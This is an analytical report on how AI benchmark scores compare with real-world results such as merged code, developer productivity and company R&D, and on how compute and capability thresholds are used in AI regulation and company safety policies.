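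METR released a longer and more open-ended suite on 20 November 2026, with results in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase in a year. The update also tested judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

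### Whether maintainers would merge the code

Open-source projects apply a stricter standard than a benchmark's automated tests, because a maintainer must read each proposed change (a pull request) and decide whether to merge it into the program.

METR (2026) compared test results with maintainers' judgments on SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 pull requests written by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. All but a small subset had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had already merged, and weren't told whether a person or a model had written each submission. They accepted only 68% of the human fixes, so METR divided every model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with 34% of its fixes accepted would therefore score 50%.

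After that adjustment, merge rates were still 24.2 percentage points below the benchmark scores (standard error 2.7). About half of the solutions that passed the tests would not have been merged. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, but others failed to fix the bug or broke other code.

The standard error understates the uncertainty in the adjustment, because METR treated the 68% as exact. That figure is based on 47 human fixes, so the true acceptance rate could be from about 54% to 80%, and the model in the example could score from 43% to 63%. Without any adjustment the gap is 34.9 points, so its existence isn't in doubt.

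It is less clear whether the gap is growing. Merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than benchmark scores (standard error 5.5), but the difference shrank to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) when METR included only models that were the best when they were released.

The comparison disadvantaged the models by giving them a single attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a rejected change. It also helped them, because the maintainers ignored the usual requirement to include tests. METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems, and doesn't claim that the models lacked the ability. Automated tests can also reject valid fixes, as OpenAI found in its audits, but in METR's small check they did so on only one of 27 issues.

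### Trials with experienced developers

Besides whether code can be merged, a company wants to know whether AI helps its programmers finish sooner. METR's best-known trial tested this (Becker, Rush and colleagues, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, with AI use randomly allowed or disallowed for each task.

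Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. Leading models of the time could solve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified on their own, so neither the benchmark nor the developers' impressions predicted the slowdown.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Ten developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For 47 new developers the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero. The design had also stopped working well, because 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Those were probably the tasks where AI helped most, so the trial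 probably understates the benefit. METR concluded that by early 2026 AI was likely speeding developers up, but that this trial couldn't show by how much.

The two trials together suggest that the slowdown of early 2025 didn't last. They also show that such an experiment will be hard to repeat, because people who rely on a tool are unwilling to give it up for half of their work.

### From code to anything people use

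Field studies can follow far more programmers than a trial can, but they measure the quality of the work less directly. He et al. (2026) found that pull requests rose to 2.09 times their baseline. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

A study can therefore find a very large effect or almost none depending on where it measures:

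| Outcome | What it is a proxy for | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Code passes tests | Code a project would accept | Tests miss poor design and damage elsewhere |
| Maintainer accepts it | Better software | Maintainers disagree, and the feature may not matter |
| More pull requests | More finished work | People can split work into smaller pieces |
| More releases | More useful products | A release may be trivial |
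| More downloads | Benefit to users | People may download software and never use it |

Even useful code may have hidden faults. Mondal and Bhardwaj cite research in which code generators with high benchmark scores introduced security weaknesses in nearly 40% of their solutions.

A bottleneck could produce figures like those of Demirer, Musolff and Yang. Suppose that writing code is 36% of the work behind a release and that the rest is design, review and talking to users. If AI made the writing 2.8 times as fast and changed nothing else, the total work per release would fall by 23%, and the same people could produce 30% more releases. This is only an arithmetic illustration, because a 180% rise in activity isn't the same as writing code 2.8 times as fast. Still, a small rise in releases doesn't necessarily mean that the models write bad code.

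### Agents inside AI companies

AI companies have the strongest reason to adopt their own tools, and two of them have published success rates on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents, working without human help, complete the tasks its researchers give them. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* gives the figures in the first two rows below. The other two rows come from drawing METR's curve through those figures, taking three hours and six hours as rough midpoints (2.8 and 5.7 on a logarithmic scale).

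| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon in this calculation doubles about every five months, close to METR's trend, while the 80% horizon barely changes. Two points a month is very little data for fitting a curve, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data. Still, the pattern may explain why people interpret the same report so differently. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* focuses on 80% success and finds much slower progress than benchmark-based forecasts predicted.

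Naam puts the 80% horizon on real work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because the real-work figures use experts' completion times, while METR times general programmers. Naam notes that an expert may be up to ten times as fast. Even with a full tenfold correction, the benchmark estimates would be three or four times as long as the real-work figures.

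OpenAI's success rates may have risen partly because researchers changed which tasks they delegated, a possibility the company acknowledges, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). The effect could be large, because agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models. If researchers had delegated only these two kinds of task, and monitoring had grown from one in five to three in five, the overall success rate would have risen from 36% to 57% without any change in the model.

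METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether AI speeds up a whole company's progress, drawing on nearly three months of access to Anthropic's data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Anthropic's employees had guessed in informal polls that the newest model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a company by the same amount.

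Even this outcome is a proxy. METR's most precise figure, 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8), comes from an index of benchmarks that are easy to check. METR thinks this index may exaggerate the real improvement. Readers also can't examine the reasoning closely, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

### Paid tasks and unpublished research

Two benchmarks from late 2025 draw on paid work done outside the AI companies. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as drafting a legal brief or preparing a spreadsheet. Experienced professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) has 240 freelance projects that clients had paid for, including architecture, animation and data analysis. Evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the model's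 work.

Graders rated GPT-5's work at least as good as the expert's on about two-fifths of the GDPval tasks, while evaluators accepted under 2% of its freelance projects. The two benchmarks cover different occupations, and the freelance projects are longer and often need video, sound or 3D models. GDPval also gives the model the files and instructions it needs. A score of 40% on GDPval therefore does not imply that a model could do 40% of freelance projects, or 40% of any person's job. Both results are a year old, and newer models may do much better, since Zhu found that scores on economic benchmarks rise largely with general capability.

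Research is a harder case because nobody knows the right answer in advance. Kirgis and co-authors (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents using Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. Another run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions ended similarly.

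Two rejections are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, and it could be as high as 84% (the upper end of a 95% interval). The study is more useful for showing where the agents failed. A benchmark that checked only whether the code ran would have counted both as successes.

### Four explanations of the gap

The merge study is the clearest evidence that tests are too tidy. METR took the same code from the same models and changed only the judge, so neither slow adoption nor the age of the models can explain why merge rates were lower than test scores. Results from METR's new judgement tasks and the rejected research papers fit the same explanation for newer models, although both samples are small. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi similarly complains that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted. The post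 is a blogger's reading of mostly negative user reports, so it shows little about how common the problem is.

Tidy tests can't fully explain the gap between test scores and field results, though. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a large gap between coding activity and releases, and their comparison uses no benchmark scores. Some of the extra code may have been bad, but bottlenecks in design, review and demand are at least as likely an explanation. Researchers could separate bad code from slow review by recording what happens to each pull request. If maintainers reject more of them, the problem is quality, and if acceptable code waits longer for review, the bottleneck is the reviewers. This matters for forecasts because a better model would fix bad code but may lengthen the review queue.

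Slow adoption probably explains part of the gap between test scores and national productivity statistics, but it does not explain most of the results here well. METR's trials randomly assigned when developers could use AI, and the merge study involved no users. At OpenAI, the median researcher's use of coding agents was worth $2,400 a day in October 2026, according to TechRadar, yet the agents completed fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks without help. Adoption in a broader sense may still matter, because people can use a tool heavily before they learn which tasks to give it.

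The age of the models explains much of the difference between the early trial and opinion today. The trial that found a slowdown used tools from early 2025, and the newest model in the merge study is Claude Sonnet 4.5, so neither result describes GPT-6.2 Astra. But the gap also appears when the model is held constant, as with GPT-5 on the two paid-work benchmarks, and OpenAI's field data are as recent as METR's latest horizon estimate.

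The evidence therefore suggests that scores overstate what a model can finish alone because tests are tidier than real work, and that faster coding adds so little to what users receive because of bottlenecks elsewhere in the process. The relative size of these two effects is unknown, because almost no study has measured more than one or two of the steps between test scores and what users receive with the same models. The merge review would be the cheapest study to repeat, since it needed four maintainers and a few hundred patches. Repeating it with current models and allowing one round of revision would show how much of the rejected code only needed feedback.

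## How proxies become thresholds in law and company policy

Regulators and companies have to decide what to do with each new model before researchers agree on how well test scores predict real results. Most set a threshold and apply extra rules to any model that crosses it. A threshold can be worth having even if the test is often wrong.

Suppose 10% of models are dangerous, and a test flags 90% of the dangerous ones but also 20% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 models, it flags 90 dangerous ones and 180 harmless ones, so only a third of the flagged models are dangerous. It clears 730, of which 10 (about 1.4%) are dangerous. If releasing a dangerous model does 20 times as much harm as restricting a harmless one, restricting a model is worthwhile once its probability of being dangerous exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. A regulator should therefore restrict the flagged models and release the others,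 although two out of three restrictions will be unnecessary.

The right decision also depends on how common dangerous models are:

| Share of models that are dangerous | Chance that a flagged model is dangerous | Chance that a cleared model is dangerous | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.3% | 0.1% | Release all |
| 10% | 33% | 1.4% | Follow the test |
| 40% | 75% | 7.7% | Restrict all |

With these costs, the test should affect the decision only if between about 1% and 29% of models are dangerous. Nobody knows the real share, and for most tests of dangerous competence nobody has measured the other two rates either.

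The relative harm of false alarms and missed cases also determines how strict the cut-off should be. Suppose a lower cut-off would catch 98 of the 100 dangerous models but flag 360 of the 900 harmless ones. If each false alarm counts as a loss of 1 and each missed case as a loss of 20, the total loss is 380 with the original cut-off and 400 with the lower one. If a missed case counts as a loss of 100, the totals are 1,180 and 560, and the lower cut-off is much better. Two regulators could therefore agree on everything about a test and still choose different thresholds because they weigh missed cases differently.

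### Training compute as a first filter

The European Union's AI Act uses the simplest proxy, the number of computer operations it takes to train a model. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*). An Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed performs about $1.9 \times 10^{20}$ operations in a week, so 1,000 of them would need about a year to reach the threshold. The developer of a model that exceeds the threshold must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

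Because this presumption can be wrong in either direction, the Act allows corrections. A developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The criteria for designation include the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users.

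Heim and Koessler defend compute as a first filter for choosing which models regulators should examine more closely. Larger training runs predictably reduce a model's errors in predicting text, and fewer errors tend to go with greater capability. Developers can estimate compute before training, when there are no benchmark scores yet, and the companies that rent out the chips can confirm the figure without learning the developer's secrets. A developer could stay under a compute threshold by using less compute, but would usually get a weaker model. The threshold also exempts small developers, who can't afford such large training runs.

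A first filter can tolerate many false alarms because each one leads only to paperwork and further tests. If that work is a tenth as burdensome as a full restriction, the 5% in the earlier example falls to about 0.5%. Heim and Koessler think compute alone should generally not decide which safeguards a model ultimately needs, because it is a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk. They would allow precautionary safeguards above a compute threshold if developers could drop them once they proved unnecessary.

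In 2024, computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. She concluded that a fixed compute threshold would soon fail to identify the models that matter. Heim and Koessler reply that she overlooks the limited purpose such thresholds can serve and misdescribes the laws that use them.

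Some later evidence supports Hooker. Better training methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. If they cut it to a third every year, an ability that once took $10^{25}$ operations would take about $10^{24}$ two years later. Heim and Koessler accept this as a reason to lower the threshold over time. But they also give reasons to raise it, since the compute used in large training runs was growing about fourfold a year, and a fixed threshold covers more developers as computing gets cheaper.

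Compute used after the main training run is a bigger problem. Heim and Koessler recommended not counting it because it was usually about 1% of the total, and at most about 14% in the large models they knew of. But they also cite estimates that improvements made after the main run can help a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. A model trained with $8 \times 10^{24}$ operations, just below the EU threshold, might then perform like one trained with $4 \times 10^{25}$ or more. The Act's explanatory text does count this later training.

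OpenAI's GPT-5 showed how much later training can matter. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, because the company put more effort into the later stages of training. GPT-5 still scored higher, so a training-compute threshold between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5. A count of training operations also leaves out the compute a model uses when answering, which can raise its scores further.

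Compute is therefore a poor way to rank leading models, but it can still separate them from the thousands of much smaller models, which is all a first filter has to do. GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 were probably both above the EU threshold. A more serious problem is that the filter would never alert a regulator to a specialised biology model trained with little compute. Heim and Koessler leave such models partly to other rules.

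In the United States, a 2023 executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 53 uses the same figure, but its heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's amended RAISE Act also uses revenue to decide which developers it covers.

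Revenue is easy to audit, and more efficient training doesn't make it obsolete. It also indicates which companies can afford to comply, but it is a poor measure of what their models can do. In California, the heavier duties apply only to developers that exceed both the compute and revenue thresholds, so the revenue test can reduce false alarms but can't add any model that falls below the compute threshold. A start-up with a dangerous model and little revenue would be exempt from those duties.

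### Tests that rule danger out and tests that rule it in

Companies generally set their own thresholds by capability. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, consider capabilities a better proxy for risk than compute, and easier to evaluate than risk itself. A company can use one test to rule out a dangerous capability and another to confirm it. The two need different cut-offs, as in this invented example where 10% of models are dangerous:

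| | Test to rule danger out | Test to rule danger in |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models flagged | 99% | 30% |
| Harmless models flagged | 60% | 1% |
| Chance that a flagged model is dangerous | 15% | 77% |
| Chance that a cleared model is dangerous | 0.3% | 7% |

A company can be fairly confident that a model that passes the first test is safe, but most of the models that test flags are harmless. If the second test flags a model, that is strong evidence of danger, while passing it is much weaker evidence of safety. The first test will flag many models that the second does not. The company has then neither ruled out nor confirmed the danger, and treating such a model as though it had crossed the threshold is a precautionary designation.

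*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* compares the wording of the companies' policies. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering or synthesis process without human help.

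OpenAI said in 2025 that it did "not have definitive evidence" that GPT-5 had reached the High level in biology, but treated it as High. It also treated GPT-5.5 as High in April 2026, and presented the model's biology and cybersecurity tests as ruling out the Critical level. The two levels therefore call for different evidence, since OpenAI applies the High safeguards when it can't exclude that level but looks for evidence that a model falls short of Critical.

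Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons make a similar distinction. The lower one, CB-1, covers significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds. CB-2 covers helping more capable groups, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, cause catastrophes far worse than COVID-19. Anthropic provisionally applied CB-1 to Claude Opus 4 and kept that designation for Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. It judged that Opus 4.7 had not crossed CB-2.

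Anthropic's report on Opus 4.7 shows how loosely these thresholds are tied to measurement. Anthropic finds it hard to be confident whether a model has crossed CB-1. It concedes that, if CB-2 is read literally, Opus 4.7 and "many models already" give significant help. It rejects that reading because the wording "does not map on to the safety risks" its policy addresses, and says it will probably revise the text.

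When a company writes a threshold and then decides, after testing, that its plain meaning doesn't apply, outsiders can't use the threshold to check the company's decision. This is true even if the threshold is badly worded and it makes sense not to follow it mechanically. The policy in force in April 2026 called for a "compelling argument" that the model does not significantly increase the likelihood of catastrophic harm by individuals or small teams. It no longer named in advance the tests that would show a model had crossed the threshold.

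Another weakness of precautionary designation is that once a company has applied safeguards to one model, it can apply them to every successor without ever finding out whether the first model needed them. This is safer than omitting safeguards that a model needs, but it means that a long series of designations is not evidence that the threshold is in the right place.

Policies also differ in what they are meant to measure. OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity depends on what a model can do, such as automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's depends on the extra harm expected from a model's help, so a model could reach OpenAI's level but not Google DeepMind's. Anthropic had no formal cyber threshold when it announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, though by the paper's reading that model met OpenAI's definition of High. OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High the same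 month and introduced safeguards.

### How risk models turn scores into probabilities

Koessler and colleagues point out that other industries set limits on risk itself. American aviation rules allow failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. The UK's nuclear regulator considers a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. To follow such a rule, an AI company would need to know how much harm to expect from a model with a given benchmark score.

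Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, from the AI risk-management organisation SaferAI, propose estimating this in six steps:

1. Choose specific scenarios by combining an attacker, a target and a method.
2. Divide each scenario into the number of attackers, how often they try, their chance of success at each stage, and the damage from a success.
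3. Estimate these quantities without AI, from past incidents, statistics and expert review.
4. Choose a benchmark relevant to each quantity and rank its tasks by difficulty.
5. Ask experts what each quantity would be if attackers had a model that could solve every task up to a certain difficulty.
6. Combine the answers, drawing thousands of random values from the range each expert considers plausible, to get a distribution of total harm.

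In the fifth step, experts first answer alone. They give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies within that range. They then discuss their reasons and answer again, but they don't have to agree.

An earlier pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), applied the fifth step to one stage of an attack. In the scenario, criminals trick someone at a large American company into letting them in, create and install malware, and then steal data or money. Experts saw five tasks from Cybench, a benchmark made up of hacking puzzles. The fastest human teams had taken between 7 minutes and five and a half hours to solve these tasks. For each task, the experts estimated the criminals' chance of successfully creating and installing the malware if that task were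 the hardest the model could solve.

To see what such estimates do to the total, suppose that ten groups each make five attempts a year, that the first and last stages each have a fixed chance of success (40% and 50%), and that a successful attack causes $10 million of damage. Only the middle column below comes from the pilot:

| Help from a model | Chance of success with the malware | Expected damage a year in the example |
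|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | $25 million |
| Leading models of early 2025 | 30% to 35% | $30 to 35 million |
| A model that saturates Cybench | 40% to 65% | $40 to 65 million |

A regulator willing to accept $40 million of damage a year could work backwards from that limit. The chance of success with the malware would have to stay below 40%, so the capability threshold would be the hardest Cybench task a model could solve before the experts' estimate reached that level. Koessler and colleagues think that, for now, companies should use risk limits to help choose capability thresholds, then base most decisions on those thresholds, because direct estimates of risk are still too unreliable.

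The experts estimated from the puzzles a model solves how well attackers would do with its help, but nobody has checked those estimates against what attackers achieve with a model of that ability. Evaluators can measure which puzzles a model solves, and incident records give some idea of how attackers do without AI, although the 25% figure used for this was also a forecast. Seven experts answered every question in the pilot, with about 15 minutes for each task, and they disagreed widely. The analysis left out two experts who had misunderstood what they were estimating.

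Experts can be badly wrong about such questions. Their forecast for novices with models in the Active Site trial, for example, was about five times too high. Errors also multiply when an attack has many stages. If experts overestimate the chance of success by a tenth at each of ten stages, their estimate for the whole attack will be about 2.6 times too high.

### What happened when the method was scaled up

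Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied all six steps to nine kinds of cyberattack. Nine human experts worked on one kind, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, and the work required 50 sets of estimates from each of them. Because this process is slow, the researchers also had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary cybersecurity experts and estimate the effect of AI in every scenario.

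For the ransomware scenario, the researchers could compare the simulated experts with human ones. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. For quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers or the damage, their estimates were often lower, by up to 70%. When the estimates were multiplied together, the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large with the human estimates as with the simulated ones. A company using the simulated estimates could therefore release a model that it would have restricted if it had used the human ones.

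In the models' estimates, the AI of late 2025 increased expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios and reduced it in the other two, espionage by leading states and ransomware attacks on large companies. The reduction arose partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools might mislead attackers or get in their way. The rest was a side effect of how the simulated experts expressed uncertainty.

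The calculation estimates the average of an unbounded quantity from its lowest plausible value $a$, most likely value $m$ and highest plausible value $b$:

$$\mu = \frac{a+4m+b}{6}$$

Suppose that without AI the damage from an attack is most likely $2 million, but could be as low as $1 million or as high as $25 million, with an average of $5.7 million. If an expert thinks AI would raise the most likely figure to $2.5 million, but gives a range of only $1 million to $4 million, the average falls to $2.5 million. The expert believes AI makes a typical attack worse, yet the average falls by more than half because the expert has left out the rare but very costly attacks. The simulated experts often narrowed the range in this way.

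They also sometimes estimated less risk from a model that could solve a harder task. That can't be right, because the instructions said the model could solve all the easier tasks too. The human experts also made mistakes. One gave a figure with AI that was only a third of the figure without it, which the expert had apparently overlooked.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They see the main benefit as making disagreements visible, since two experts who both call a risk "significant" may have very different numbers in mind. Most company policies lack this advantage. Researchers could also eventually validate the method by checking its precise predictions against outcomes.

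In one check, Murray and colleagues changed 3 of the 12 probabilities that an expert was reviewing, and the expert objected to all three. This suggests that reviewers notice implausible figures for attacks without AI, which there is some evidence about, but it doesn't show that they would notice a wrong estimate of what AI adds. Murray and colleagues also compared different groups of experts, but acknowledge that two groups can agree and both be wrong.

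They hope to publish predictions before an uplift trial and compare them with the result, which would be a better check. They also predict that attacks in which criminals lock and steal a victim's data will become much more common once models saturate BountyBench, a test that uses real software flaws. Security companies could look for that increase, but defences and attackers' tools will have changed by then, so it would be hard to attribute the increase to AI.

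Another problem is that Cybench is nearly saturated. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* reports that the best score was about 93% by July 2026. The pilot's top estimate, a 40% to 65% chance of success with the malware, should therefore apply to today's leading models. If those models keep improving, the estimate will stay the same, because Cybench has no harder tasks to link it to.

### Grades for the companies' frameworks

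*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the safety policies of twelve AI companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could make up much of the shortfall without new science.

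Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition, and hedged on important steps like pausing development with phrases such as "may consider". Outsiders can't judge whether a capability threshold is too high unless the company states what level of harm the threshold is supposed to prevent.

The grades measure companies' written policies, which may be better or worse than their practices. They also depend on judgement, and the criteria follow an earlier proposal by SaferAI's own staff, so a company that manages risk differently from that proposal could score badly. Some companies have since changed their policies, including Anthropic, which rewrote its policy in February 2026. The absence of any numerical limit on risk is easier to verify than the exact percentages.

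SB 53 may discourage companies from being more specific, because it allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer breaks its own framework. It is much easier to show that a company broke a promise to restrict any model scoring above 50% on a named test than a promise to take "appropriate" measures. A minimum threshold that applied to every company would reduce the advantage of being vague.

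### Proposals for common thresholds

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes such a minimum for cybersecurity. A model would trigger stronger safeguards if it could complete AISI's 32-step network at all, with a fixed harness, a budget of 100 million tokens and a number of runs set in advance. The lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate would have to be above zero, so that the decision doesn't rest on one lucky run.

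That safeguard doesn't work, because the kind of interval the paper specifies has a lower end above zero whenever at least one run succeeds. One completion is therefore enough to trigger the rule, and its strictness depends largely on the number of runs. A model that completes the network 5% of the time would have a 40% chance of triggering the rule in 10 runs and a 92% chance in 50. One completion may still be a sensible trigger, but regulators should choose the number of runs with this in mind.

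The paper also estimates the harm that a model as capable as Mythos Preview could cause if anyone could use it over the internet. For each kind of attack, it multiplies the number of attempts by the chance of success and the damage per success, then subtracts the harm expected without AI. The total is $67.9 billion a year. To bring this below $1 billion, safeguards would have to reduce attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of its level under public access.

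Most of the inputs are the researchers' own assumptions, as they make clear. They start from an estimate of $500 billion a year in cybercrime worldwide, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They attribute nearly three-quarters of the added harm to simple attacks such as phishing, and they leave out any benefit of AI to defenders. They therefore stand by only the broad conclusion that public access would add more than $1 billion of harm a year. That is an annual total, while the $1 billion in SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk refers to a single incident.

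The same approach produced no threshold for biology. An attacker has to get through several stages, from choosing an agent to releasing it, and there is too little data on how much AI changes the chance of success at each one. Existing tests mostly cover the early stages, which depend on information, and there is no agreed way to test how much AI helps with stabilising or spreading an agent. The paper is right not to propose a number, because it would have been a guess that looked like a measurement.

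*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a proposal from Amazon, sets out what a trial has to find before a company can say that a model has crossed a threshold. In its trial, people with limited scientific training wrote plans for attacks meant to cause at least 100 casualties, with or without a model. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. The framework distinguishes early warning signs, such as instructions as good as an expert teacher's, from a confirmed improvement in the plans.

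Models sometimes gave expert-level instructions in all four fields (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), but the study confirmed a material improvement only for radiological weapons. A company that acted on the quality of the instructions alone would have flagged all four. Like Anthropic's biology trials, though, the study graded only written plans.

The study also has a flaw in how it measured a model's help with improving an existing plan. It compared people's plans from the first day with the versions they revised with a model on the second. Nobody revised a plan without a model, so any improvement from more time or a second look would count as help from the model. The other comparison, between people who started with a model and people who started without one, doesn't have this problem.

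### Acting before a proxy is validated

The main argument for acting on an unvalidated proxy is that waiting is also a decision. A flagged model in the first example has a one-in-three chance of being dangerous. Suppose a three-month trial would settle whether it is. If losses build up steadily and a missed case does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, the expected loss from leaving the model unrestricted during the trial is ten times that from restricting it. For a catastrophe the ratio could be far higher, and there might be no clear evidence of the danger before it happened.

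Critics can reply that this argument would justify almost any restriction, because anyone can assume an arbitrarily large loss from a missed case. False alarms do harm when they stop biologists from getting help with vaccine research or security staff from testing their own systems. Koessler and colleagues warn that relying on estimated risk also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates and requires somebody to decide how much harm is acceptable in return for AI's benefits. They think governments have the most legitimate claim to make that decision.

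A published cut-off also gives developers a target, as Colombia's did for local officials. A bad threshold can make people less careful about the models below it. A company that releases a model because it scored just below the threshold relies on the proxy as much as one that restricts a model just above it. When the proxy is for dangerous competence, a mistaken release could do much more harm than a mistaken restriction.

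The case for acting early is strongest when a company can reverse the measure. For example, it can remove extra safeguards if a trial finds little uplift. Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, so an unvalidated score is a better reason to delay publication than to go ahead. The same reasoning supports compute-based rules that require only notification and testing.

Early action can also prevent anyone from learning whether it was necessary. If safeguards stop people from misusing a model, incident records will look the same whether the model was dangerous or harmless. Regulators could attach a deadline to each precautionary designation, by which the company would have to test the unrestricted model in a controlled trial and publish the result. The company could then relax the safeguards only if the trial was large enough to rule out a worrying effect.
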